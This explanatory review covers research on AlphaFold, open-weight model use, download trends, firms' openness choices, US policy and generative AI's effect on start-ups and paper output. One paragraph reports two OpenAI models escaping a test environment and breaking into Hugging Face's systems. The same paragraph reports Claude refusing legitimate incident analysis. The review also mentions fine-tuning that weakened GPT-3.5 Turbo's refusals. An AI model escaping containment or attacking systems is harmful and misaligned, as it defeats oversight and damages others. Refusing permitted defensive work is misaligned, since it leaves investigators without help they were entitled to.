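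A delay would be unsurprising, because a protein's structure helps with only part of drug development. Chemists can use it to choose molecules that might fit the protein, but they usually start only after someone has shown that the protein matters in a disease. Biologists have not yet done this research for most of the proteins with newly predicted structures. Some of these proteins may never become useful drug targets, since structural biologists spent five decades working on the medically important ones first. Animal studies and clinical trials follow the chemistry, and the whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years.

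Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, one of which is spent finding the protein's structure. A perfect, free prediction would cut the total to eleven years, or by about 8%. No improvement in structure prediction could save more than that, because the other eleven years consist of different work. Freely available structures could still lead chemists to targets they would never have tried, but the resulting drugs would have to go through the same trials. Richardson (2026) suggests in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* that AlphaFold 2 covers too small a part of research and development to have produced a large boost downstream, and that five years may be too short to see one.

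### Large gains for users, a flat total for the field

Richardson also co-wrote a study that followed scientists instead of proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, count a researcher as an adopter from the first time they cite AlphaFold 2. They compare the change in each adopter's output with the change for similar structural biologists. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, received support from Google DeepMind for the work but says it kept control of the methods and conclusions.

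Adopters deposited 45 to 49% more structures than the comparison group, depending on the measure. The gain for whole laboratories was 27 to 44%. Researchers published only 2.5% more papers, and that estimate is uncertain because adopters' publication counts may already have been growing differently before they adopted. Patents cited adopters' work 23% more often, but researchers who took up other leading protein-prediction methods saw a similar increase. Clinical articles did not cite adopters significantly more often.

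The gain of nearly half in structures seems hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number stayed flat. Selection probably explains part of the gain, because well-funded laboratories with ambitious projects may take up new tools sooner. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule this out. The way they date adoption may inflate the gain further. Scientists often cite AlphaFold in the paper that announces a new structure, so a researcher can be counted as an adopter just as a long project produces its result. But both problems can arise with other methods too, and researchers who adopted other leading methods mostly showed no clear increase in structures, which makes it less likely that selection explains the whole gain.

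Even a real gain among adopters would be hard to see in the total number of structures. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold had raised the output of the researchers behind those papers by 45%, then without it they would have produced about 14 structures for every 20 they did produce, and the whole field's output would have been only about 6% lower. Changes in funding or disruption from the pandemic could easily hide a difference of that size. Hill and Stein's count of structures compares output before and after the release, with no second field to show what would have happened otherwise.

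Researchers may also have spent the time they saved on harder proteins. Sun and colleagues found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold rest on less precise experimental data. Once they allowed for that, the finished structures were no worse than others. A laboratory that used to solve two easy proteins a year and now solves two difficult ones has gained from AlphaFold, even though it produces the same number of structures.

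### New territory or familiar ground

The studies disagree about whether AlphaFold led experimenters to less familiar proteins. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that adopters had 53% higher odds of depositing a structure with a fold unlike any already known. Sun and colleagues found that, across the whole field, the share of structures from new groups of proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after the release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued. The change appeared mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, as one would expect if AlphaFold caused it, but Sun and colleagues cannot fully rule out the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic as an explanation.

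Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a less optimistic conclusion. They argue that a prediction lowers the value of experiments that would only recover the predicted shape, but also lowers the cost of experiments that use the shape to learn something else, such as how the protein moves or what it binds to. They compared how experimental work changed across about 530,000 proteins, according to how much of each protein AlphaFold predicts with confidence.

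For a fully covered protein, AlphaFold raised deposits of structures by 41%, and deposits of further structures of proteins already in the archive by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that laboratories produced tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. Structures showing known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules became more common, while new folds became rarer.

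The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Sun and colleagues group together proteins that are at least 70% identical, so a protein can count as new even if laboratories have already solved a fairly close relative. Mohnen and Gans measure how far a protein is from its nearest solved relative. They also compare proteins with one another, so their estimate excludes any increase shared by all proteins. But these differences can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues see the improvement mainly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans find no additional first structures. Hill and Stein also cite work by Qian, who finds that structural biologists are moving away from well-predicted proteins.

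The question also matters for future AI systems, because developers train them on experimentally determined structures. A laboratory that determines the structure of a protein unlike the familiar ones improves the training data for everyone but bears the full cost. If AlphaFold makes work on familiar proteins more attractive, later models may have less training data on other proteins.

### Which scientists benefited

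A free tool does not necessarily help everyone equally. Yu (2026) found in *The Impacts of AI at Scale* that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited peers to incorporate AlphaFold 2 successfully into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened. The average experience of leading authors on protein structure papers also rose. In the mouse and Bell cases, by contrast, newcomers gained the most.

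Yu compares structural biologists with life scientists in other fields. The comparison includes every structural biologist, whether or not they used AlphaFold, so Yu doesn't have to determine who adopted it and when. The number of papers structural biologists published did not change, but their new projects received 10% more citations. These results fit the small publication effect in the Innovation Growth Lab study and suggest that scientists used AlphaFold more to do different or better work than to write more papers. Citations could also have risen because AlphaFold was fashionable.

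The finding on inequality is less certain. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson describe a 2024 version of Yu's study in which AlphaFold narrowed the citation gap within structural biology. In their own data, experienced experimenters gained no more from AlphaFold than others did. If the newer result holds, one plausible reason is that a free structure is most useful to people who already have a well-equipped laboratory and know which protein to study next.

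### AlphaFold 3 and the restricted server

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This made it more relevant to drug discovery than AlphaFold 2, and this time the companies did not release the code. They described the method in *Nature* and offered a free website for non-commercial use. The site limited each person's daily predictions and accepted only a short list of small molecules, so a chemist could not use it to test a new drug candidate. More than 1,000 scientists endorsed a letter criticising *Nature* for publishing the paper without the code.

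DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, again for non-commercial use only, and provided the weights to academics who applied for them. By then other groups were already rebuilding the model from its published description. The Chinese company Baidu had released HelixFold3, and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released Chai-1 in September 2024. In November, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, with code and weights that companies could also use. The OpenFold consortium, which had earlier reproduced AlphaFold 2, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

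Outsiders could catch up this quickly because the paper explained the method in detail, the experimental structures for training were public, and training took far less compute than it does for a frontier language model. Withholding the code delayed open use by only months. The delay could be considerably longer for a model with a secret method or a much larger training run.

None of the studies discussed here measures the harm from the delay, because all of them concern AlphaFold 2. But the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 allow a comparison that the release of AlphaFold 2 did not, because only some people and some uses had access. Economists could compare research on the small molecules that the website accepted with research on similar ones that it did not, or compare academic laboratories with companies. Either comparison would cover only the few months before the open versions appeared. Laboratories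 can also keep a deposited structure private for up to a year, and papers and patents take even longer to appear, so a modest harm could go undetected.

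## What people build when model weights can be downloaded

Biologists could get AlphaFold 2's predictions from a database without running the model. People who download a language model's weights usually want to do something with the model itself that a paid service doesn't allow.

### What researchers do with the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET review, also recorded how common each kind of work was. It covered papers from 2019 to 2024 that used any of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. The table gives each use's share of the 258 papers that needed weights, many of which had several uses. The last column shows what OpenAI's fine-tuning service, one of the more flexible ones, offered for the company's closed models in June 2025.

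| Use | Share of papers | Through OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Three preset methods, up to 512 MB of data |
| Examining internals | 27% | Only error and accuracy during training |
| Compression | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining (adding general knowledge from large amounts of text) | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |

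In most of the fine-tuning papers, researchers trained a model on new data. A team at Ohio State University, for example, built a chemistry dataset and trained several open models on it. One of those models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading closed models of the time, on many chemistry tasks.

Other papers used an open model to test a new method. In 2021 Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to show that they could adapt a model to a task while leaving a large part of its parameters unchanged, and more than 4,000 papers have since cited their work. A year later, another university team changed how GPT-2 handles long texts so that it needed less memory and ran faster. At least seven other papers in CSET's sample used that technique. Anyone who trains models can adopt such methods, so companies that keep their own weights secret also benefit from open weights.

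Almost all of the 137 papers that used closed models only prompted them. Miller and colleagues found no fine-tuning among the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, and needed a special search to find eight that fine-tuned older OpenAI models. Researchers can still do useful work with closed models. One team prompted GPT-4 to write and score feedback on other models' answers, producing more than a million items for training new models. Another used OpenAI's service to show that a handful of hostile examples could make GPT-3.5 Turbo less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers studying how the most capable models behave usually have to use closed ones.

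The limits in the table are commercial decisions, and they change. OpenAI halved its 1 GB data limit while Miller and colleagues were conducting their review, and it also added new training methods. A closed developer could offer much more, but it would risk exposing its trade secrets.

### Private data, offline use and repeatable experiments

Downloadable weights are also useful to people who don't publish research. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can fine-tune it on patient records without sending them to another company. Programmers can compress a model to fit on a device. One team in CSET's sample ran a compressed version of Llama 3 on a MacBook and a Xiaomi phone. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which can't wait for a distant server or risk losing its connection.

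*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members wanted privacy, reliability, room to experiment and freedom from a provider's content rules. They complained that the software was confusing and that closed models performed better. Forum members are enthusiasts, so the study is a good guide to why people choose local models but not to how many do.

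People can use downloaded models for serious work that a provider's rules would block. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The investigators then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that Nvidia had compressed, though attackers can download the same model.

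Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat. When a company retires a closed model, nobody can rerun the studies that used it. Even while a closed model is available, researchers may not know which version they are testing. A team that evaluated ChatGPT's mathematical ability through its website had this problem.

Outsiders usually can't repeat a model's training. None of the eight model families in CSET's review came with its original training data, and the trend is towards more secrecy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

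### Did LLaMA's release lead to more research?

CSET's review can't show whether open weights led to more research. Habibi's study comes closest to answering that question. On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, an advanced language model, to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Habibi counted weekly contributions on GitHub, where programmers share and edit code. The study compares about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for language-model papers with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. It leaves out Meta's employees.

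The language-model researchers contributed less in the first week, perhaps because they were busy trying out LLaMA. Their activity then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. In the main difference-in-differences estimate, contributions rose by 120% of each person's earlier average, relative to the comparison group. Other methods and time windows give increases of 40 to 140%. The earlier average was low, so the increase amounts to about 0.8 contributions per person per week.

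The main weakness of this result is that a boom in language models was already under way. ChatGPT was three months old when LLaMA was released, and people who maintain unrelated software are a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done without LLaMA. Habibi acknowledges the problem and has no data on who used the model. Activity among language-model researchers was already growing faster before the release, although adjusting for that trend barely changes the estimate. Ending the study the day before GPT-4 appeared in mid-March makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Neither check accounts for the excitement that ChatGPT had started.

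The choice of researchers may also inflate the estimate. Habibi identified them from papers published up to January 2024, so the group includes people who were writing code for a 2023 paper during the weeks when the study looks for an increase. Many of them would have been busier that spring even without the release. A better comparison group would be language-model researchers who only send prompts, because the boom affected them too but they had less use for LLaMA's weights. The study makes it plausible that the release stimulated research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

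### Downloads and the shift to Chinese models

Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, analyzed its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found 2.2 billion downloads, counting each user at most once a day. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion drew in hobbyists and online communities, and the three companies' share fell sharply.

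Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Individuals and online groups without a clear nationality had most of the rest. Downloads of a repackaged model count toward whoever repackaged it, so many of the remaining downloads were probably of Chinese or American models under another name.

The Chinese lead has since grown. Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 of the main open language models and count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. For the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, but that figure includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's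 Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*.

By these counts, Qwen drew almost as many downloads in seven months as all models had in the previous five years. Much of that probably reflects different counting methods, because Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads, and automated software often downloads the same model repeatedly. Download totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, but Chinese models have moved ahead by every count.

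Most of these downloads are of small models. theCUBE Research reports that, among models on the site that state their size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. Large models may matter more than their share of downloads suggests, since one company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. But the download figures mostly measure the spread of small, cheap tools far from the frontier.

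### When a modified model counts as innovation

By August 2026, Hugging Face listed 151,448 models derived from Qwen. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. When the Hugging Face total was 134,553, the site classified about 70% of them as adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves without changing the original weights. Another 21% were fine-tuned models, and 7% were compressed copies. Among derivatives of Black Forest Labs' image models, 97% are adapters.

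A compressed copy of a model can't do anything the original couldn't, but it may spread the innovation by letting far more people use the model. In the records that Longpre and colleagues studied, a group that repackages models for personal computers had 16.4% of the downloads of recently created models, while DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had 9.6%.

Fine-tuned models and adapters are harder to judge. The Ohio State chemistry model could do something existing models did badly, which seems a fair minimum for calling it new. Thousands of other derivatives may be course exercises or slight variations on a drawing style. One way to identify the new ones is to check whether anyone else built on them.

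*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 2.56 million models, about 750,000 of which had usable information about the models they were derived from. Most had few or no derivatives of their own, and 43.7% of the models in the final network belonged to a single connected family that includes Qwen, GPT-2 and Google's older model BERT.

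For each model that had both a parent and descendants, Wei and colleagues looked at what other developers built over the next 90 days. They counted the new models based on it alone (X), on its parent alone (Z) and on both (Y), and calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

A score of 1 means developers moved entirely to the new model, and −1 means they all stayed with its parent. The average across 29,286 models was −0.53, and many scored close to −1. Wei and colleagues conclude that most models reinforce an existing line of development and few start a new one.

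But the index largely measures popularity. Suppose someone fine-tunes Qwen for legal work and 20 people build on the result, while 980 others start from Qwen itself. The legal model scores (20 − 980) / 1,000, or −0.96, even if it is a real advance. The index also leaves out new base models because they have no recorded parent. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2, the site's records may not have linked them, so the index can miss the most important changes.

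Even without the index, it is clear that developers build on a few base models, but one common figure exaggerates this concentration. Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative have both said that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. The figure seems to come from a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who combined the 200 most popular models from each week over five years. The combined list contained 2,875 different models, which together accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

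Clustering is also to be expected with a general-purpose tool. Many products used the transistor, and electronics kept advancing. The risk is depending on the few companies that supply the base models, because they can stop releasing them.

Counts of derivatives also miss some of the most valuable results. They leave out the methods that researchers tested on GPT-2, because these aren't models, and the models that companies keep for their own products. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, the coding tool Cursor based its Composer model on a Chinese open-weight model. Composer is probably worth more than most of the derivatives on Hugging Face put together, but a count of uploads may not include it.

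### Why companies open and close their models

Companies give up income when they release weights, so how long they keep doing it depends on their reasons. In a study of 86 models, Habibi found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model if it led the best open one by 10 points out of 100 on a standard knowledge test. For a given lead, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely than other companies to release a model.

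Habibi explains this with a mathematical model of a company that owns some of the products that could use its AI. If the company keeps the AI closed, it earns fees from outside firms but has to improve the AI alone. If it opens the AI, it loses the fees, but outsiders help improve the AI, which makes the company's own products better. A small company has few products that would benefit, so it prefers the fees. A mid-sized company gains the most from opening. A company that owns nearly all the possible products does most of the improving itself and gains little from outside help. Willingness to open therefore rises with size and then falls. The data fit the rise, since large technology companies release more than smaller ones, but Habibi has no evidence for the fall. The numbers in the model are illustrative.

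*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that focuses on keeping customers. A firm that builds a product on someone's AI model gradually learns that model's quirks, so the next version becomes cheaper to adapt. This is the "data flywheel," in which use creates experience and experience leads to more use. But published tools and information also make it easier for the firm to switch to a rival's model.

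The developer's best strategy depends on how much customers learn from using the model. If they learn little, they will leave anyway, so the developer opens everything and charges a high fee. If they learn more, they are worth keeping, so the developer holds back information that would help them switch. If they learn a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to get them using the model early. Their experience then makes them less likely to leave, so the developer can be more open again.

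Xu and colleagues use this to show how a rule requiring full openness could backfire. A developer that had planned to charge little and keep its customers would expect to lose them under the rule, so it would raise its fee at once. Customers might then do less with the model, even though it had become easier to adapt. The problem can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to another model. Hobbyists probably can, since Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average before people move on. A company with a finished product and paying customers may find it much harder to switch.

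Governments can also reward openness. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules, so it matters how the law defines open source. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, show in theory that a stricter definition can change what a developer releases, depending on how capable the model was to begin with.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data from Hugging Face to compare the benefits and costs of openness. In their preliminary estimate, the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the difference to the value of what developers learn from outsiders and build into later models. But their method assumes that companies choose the most profitable level of openness, and treats whatever the immediate benefits can't explain as long-term value. It would therefore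 count a model released by mistake, or to hurt a rival, as an investment in the future.

Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025. Habibi cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2023 explanation that Meta wanted to build the technology into all its products and did not expect much revenue from Llama soon. That fits the middle of the upside-down U. In April 2026, however, Meta introduced Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid service, without downloadable weights.

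Habibi's theory suggests two possible reasons. Meta may have thought its new model far enough ahead of the free ones to be worth charging for. Or it may have expected less help from outsiders, many of whom had moved to Qwen. Nobody has tested either explanation. OpenAI went partly the other way in August 2025, when it released open-weight models called gpt-oss but kept its best models closed. Habibi's results would predict this, because a company gives up less when it opens a model that isn't its best.

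### The American dispute over open weights

More than 200 organisations signed an open letter on 24 July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open weights too early. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that start-ups and universities can build on open models without paying frontier prices, and that customers keep control of their data and what they have learned. It also argues that security teams need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It concedes that nobody can take weights back after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories ask for shared datasets and for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. They also defend lawful distillation as a normal technique.

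Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of free models, because they can earn money from models that somebody else paid to train. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten charge for running open models. Hugging Face and Interconnects AI, where Lambert and Brand work, also signed, which means much of the data on open models comes from supporters of the letter. OpenAI signed although it keeps its best models closed, but Anthropic did not. None of this makes the letter's arguments wrong, and CSET's review supports the one about research, but the letter gives no figures for any of them.

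It also never mentions China. Four months later, on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) in The Record, the chairs accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The report names Airbnb, Cursor's maker and DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

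The chairs and the signatories both want more American open weights and differ mainly over what companies should use in the meantime. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models. Its commentary says those who want restrictions have offered little or no evidence of a threat. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because a car maker shut out of a market loses sales, while Alibaba earns nothing directly from a free download.

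A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China. The model could still behave badly in ways its users don't notice, which is a harder problem because inspecting the weights can't easily rule it out when the training data are secret. Most American open-weight models have the same problem, but American courts have jurisdiction over their developers.

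Whether removal would take years, as the chairs warn, depends on how much of a company's experience with one model carries over to another. The same unknown determines whether forced openness backfires in the theory of Xu and colleagues. A company that can move its data, tests and software to an American model within weeks has little reason to fear dependence on Qwen, and it would lose little under a ban if the American model were about as good.

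## New firms and research after generative AI became widely available

Most start-ups that use generative AI pay for hosted services. Bena and colleagues searched company blogs, job postings and interviews for mentions of the AI tools that American start-ups use in their own operations. OpenAI's products accounted for 49% of the mentions and Anthropic's for 22%. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's tools made up the rest. The growth in new firms since 2022 is therefore mainly evidence about hosted services that anyone can pay for, and it has little bearing on open weights.

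### From Claude conversations to new firms

Bena and colleagues measure an industry's exposure to generative AI from records of what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic sorts millions of conversations by job task and publishes each task's share of the total. The researchers combine about 19,000 tasks into scores for 923 occupations, then average the scores for each industry, weighting each occupation by its share of the industry's staff. If programmers score 0.4 and make up 30% of the staff, and every other occupation in the industry scores 0, the industry scores 0.12. Software firms score high, while mining and delivery services score low.

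The researchers then split the industries at the median score and compare the change in the number of new firms in each half from 2020–2022 to 2023–2024. The argument could be circular, because the scores come from conversations in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. A wave of new software firms using Claude would itself have made software look more exposed. But two older indices that don't rely on Claude rank industries in much the same order, and scores built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot give similar results.

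The headline figure of 20% more start-ups comes from a commercial business directory, which can be used to compare nearly 300 narrow industries. US Census data, which cover only about 20 broad sectors, show much smaller differences. Applications to start a business rose 3.8% more in the exposed sectors, and the Census Bureau's projections of new employers rose about 6% more.

Part of the gap probably arises because the 20% figure gives every industry equal weight, whatever its size. An industry that goes from 4 new firms a year to 5 counts as much as one that goes from 499 to 599. In half of the cases, an industry had seven or fewer new firms in a year. The 20% therefore describes a typical narrow industry, and the smaller Census figures are probably a better guide to the total number of new firms.

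Entry rose only among firms that started with fewer employees than was usual in their industry. In a separate sample, start-ups in exposed fields had about one fewer employee at the end of their first year than they otherwise would have; the average was 4.6. There were enough new firms to make up for their smaller size, and total employment at firms less than two years old rose 7.4% more in exposed industries, although that estimate is only marginally significant.

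Industries exposed to generative AI gained over 20% more new firms than other industries did outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the centres of American venture capital (investment in young firms in return for a share of them). In those three states, they gained no more than other industries. The number of new firms even fell in counties that already specialised in the industry concerned. Bena and colleagues suggest that AI now supplies some of the expertise that founders used to find by moving to a hub, and that small teams need less money from investors.

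### Why exposure is not the same as access

These figures compare industries by how much use they had for AI, not by whether they could get it. If OpenAI had sold ChatGPT only to a hundred large companies, those companies might have developed the same products, or nobody might have. The data can't show which, because they include no founders who wanted the tool but couldn't get it. The comparison also leaves out any gain that all industries shared, so the total effect of ChatGPT's release remains unknown.

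The location of the new firms is weak evidence that a selective release would have missed many of the founders who responded to the public one. A developer choosing a few partners would probably have picked established companies and well-funded start-ups, many of them in the three states where entry did not rise. Some of the founders left out might still have started their firms using finished products bought from those partners.

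Despite wide access to AI services, these firms still depend on the companies that train the models. Among start-ups founded in 2023 or later that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8% sold products that depend on generative AI. Only 1.3% of all such start-ups in the sample worked on core models or the infrastructure and data beneath them, and 5.2% had little need for other companies' AI services. A supplier that raised its prices or withdrew its service could therefore damage many new firms at once. Bena and colleagues advise governments that want growth from AI to ensure reliable access to the models.

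### Existing start-ups shed staff

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. They measured what share of each firm's work AI could do, based on the jobs its employees held just before ChatGPT's release. After the release, employment at a start-up where AI could do all of the work fell by about 8% relative to one where it could do none.

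Hardly any real start-up fits that description. The average exposure was 31%, and most firms were within ten percentage points of it. Gupta and colleagues estimate a fall of 3.1% at the median start-up, but they calculate this using a median exposure of 40.5%, while they report 31% when describing the sample. With 31%, the fall would be 2.4%.

Employment fell because more people left, not because firms hired less. About half of those who left were out of work for about six months, and many took jobs that paid less. Employment fell most at firms where a founder had a computer science degree, which suggests that technical founders reorganised work around the new tools faster. More exposed firms also published more code and were more likely to reach the top sales group and to raise another round of funding. These gains are less certain than the fall in employment, since the researchers could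 match only a fifth of the firms to code records and fewer than half to sales data.

New start-ups replaced most of the lost jobs. Gupta and colleagues divided the country into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new start-ups per quarter rose 6% in the more exposed half relative to the rest, and total start-up employment hardly changed. Venture capital firms that specialised in exposed markets made about 8% more first investments, but the average investment was 12% smaller. The 6% rise is close to the Census figures on new employers, though Gupta and colleagues count only the kind of firm that might attract venture capital.

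### More entrants, less of an edge

Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, compared software start-ups that used generative AI in openly developed products with similar start-ups that did not. The adopters raised about 15% less funding, and the gap was larger in markets with many similar adopters. But start-ups that aimed at broad markets and adopted within six months of the technology's release raised about 30% more.

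A tool open to everyone can bring in new firms and, for the same reason, make each of them less profitable. Suppose customers spend 1,200 a year, divided equally among the firms in a market, and running a firm costs 300, so the market can support four firms. If AI lowers the cost to 200 for one firm, that firm makes a profit of 100 and the number of firms stays at four. If AI lowers the cost for everybody, two more firms enter and each of the six takes in 200, which only covers its costs. An early adopter therefore keeps the profit of 100 only until the others catch up, which would explain why adopting within six months seemed to pay.

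The 15% funding shortfall has other possible explanations. Adopters may need less money because they employ fewer people, in which case raising less is a sign of efficiency. They also develop their products in the open, where rivals can read the code, so they may have lost some of their edge by publishing their work rather than by using a common tool. The early adopters may have been better teams to begin with, since matching can only remove differences that the researchers could observe. But the shortfall is larger in crowded markets, as one would expect if easy imitation were part of the problem.

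The effect on innovation depends on whether the six firms in the example make different things. If they do, customers get products that four firms would not have offered. If all six build similar interfaces to the same AI model, the extra entry mostly duplicates work, as free access to a patented idea can. Kim and Kang's findings give some support to the less hopeful view. They found many more launches on Product Hunt after ChatGPT's release, but no gain for solo founders among the top-ranked products. The funding and entry data do not measure how different the new products are from one another.

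### How much more do scientists write?

Researchers have faced a similar surge in new papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts written before 2023 and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them, and counted an author as an LLM adopter from the first paper it flagged. Adopters then posted 36% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities.

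The gains were generally largest for people who write in a second language. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89% more papers, depending on the site, compared with 24 to 46% more for authors with European names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If these differences are real, wide access narrowed a gap that had little to do with scientific ability.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argued in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) that the way the study dates adoption can create an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose an author posts one paper in each of 50 months out of 100, and a detector flags 20 of those papers at random. The author then posted in 30 of the 80 months without a flag, or 37.5%. Every month before the first flag is a month without one, so the author seems to post in 37.5% of months before "adopting"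 AI and in 50% afterwards, an increase of a third, even though the author's posting rate never changed.

Renault and colleagues repeated the original analysis with papers flagged at random, papers flagged for neutral keywords, and data from before ChatGPT. Output appeared to rise after "adoption" each time, though less in the older data. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) with methods that avoid this problem, such as identifying adopters in one year and measuring their output in another. Adopters still produced more, and the same tests found no effect in data from before ChatGPT.

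The link between AI use and output therefore seems real, but the original percentages may be too high. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the field, cites a separate estimate of 15% more output in 2023 and 36% in 2024, also based on AI use inferred from the text. None of these comparisons can rule out that ambitious people, or people with papers nearly finished, were the first to try the tools. The preprint data also end before reasoning models and AI research assistants arrived, so they probably reflect help with writing more than help with research.

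### Better papers or just smoother ones?

Polished writing has become a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The study checked in June 2024 whether preprints from 2023 onwards had been published, so many had little time to get through peer review. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

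This shows that editors can no longer use good prose as a rough filter, at a time when they have more papers to read. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit of AI for scientists outside the English-speaking world. The evidence doesn't establish that the average paper got worse.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, are more optimistic about research quality. They scored over a million publications from 2004 to 2024 for creativity, defined as novelty combined with later citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best at combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted a model to a scientific problem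 did better at introducing new concepts, identified by new phrases.

The second group is more relevant to the debate about openness, because adapting a model usually requires more access than a chat window gives. But better scientists may be more likely to adapt models, and papers on AI may attract citations because the subject is fashionable. Much of the AI in the sample is also older machine learning, not the generative AI that became widely available in 2022.

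### Is science getting narrower?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, they concluded that AI benefits individual scientists but narrows the focus of science as a whole. They used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

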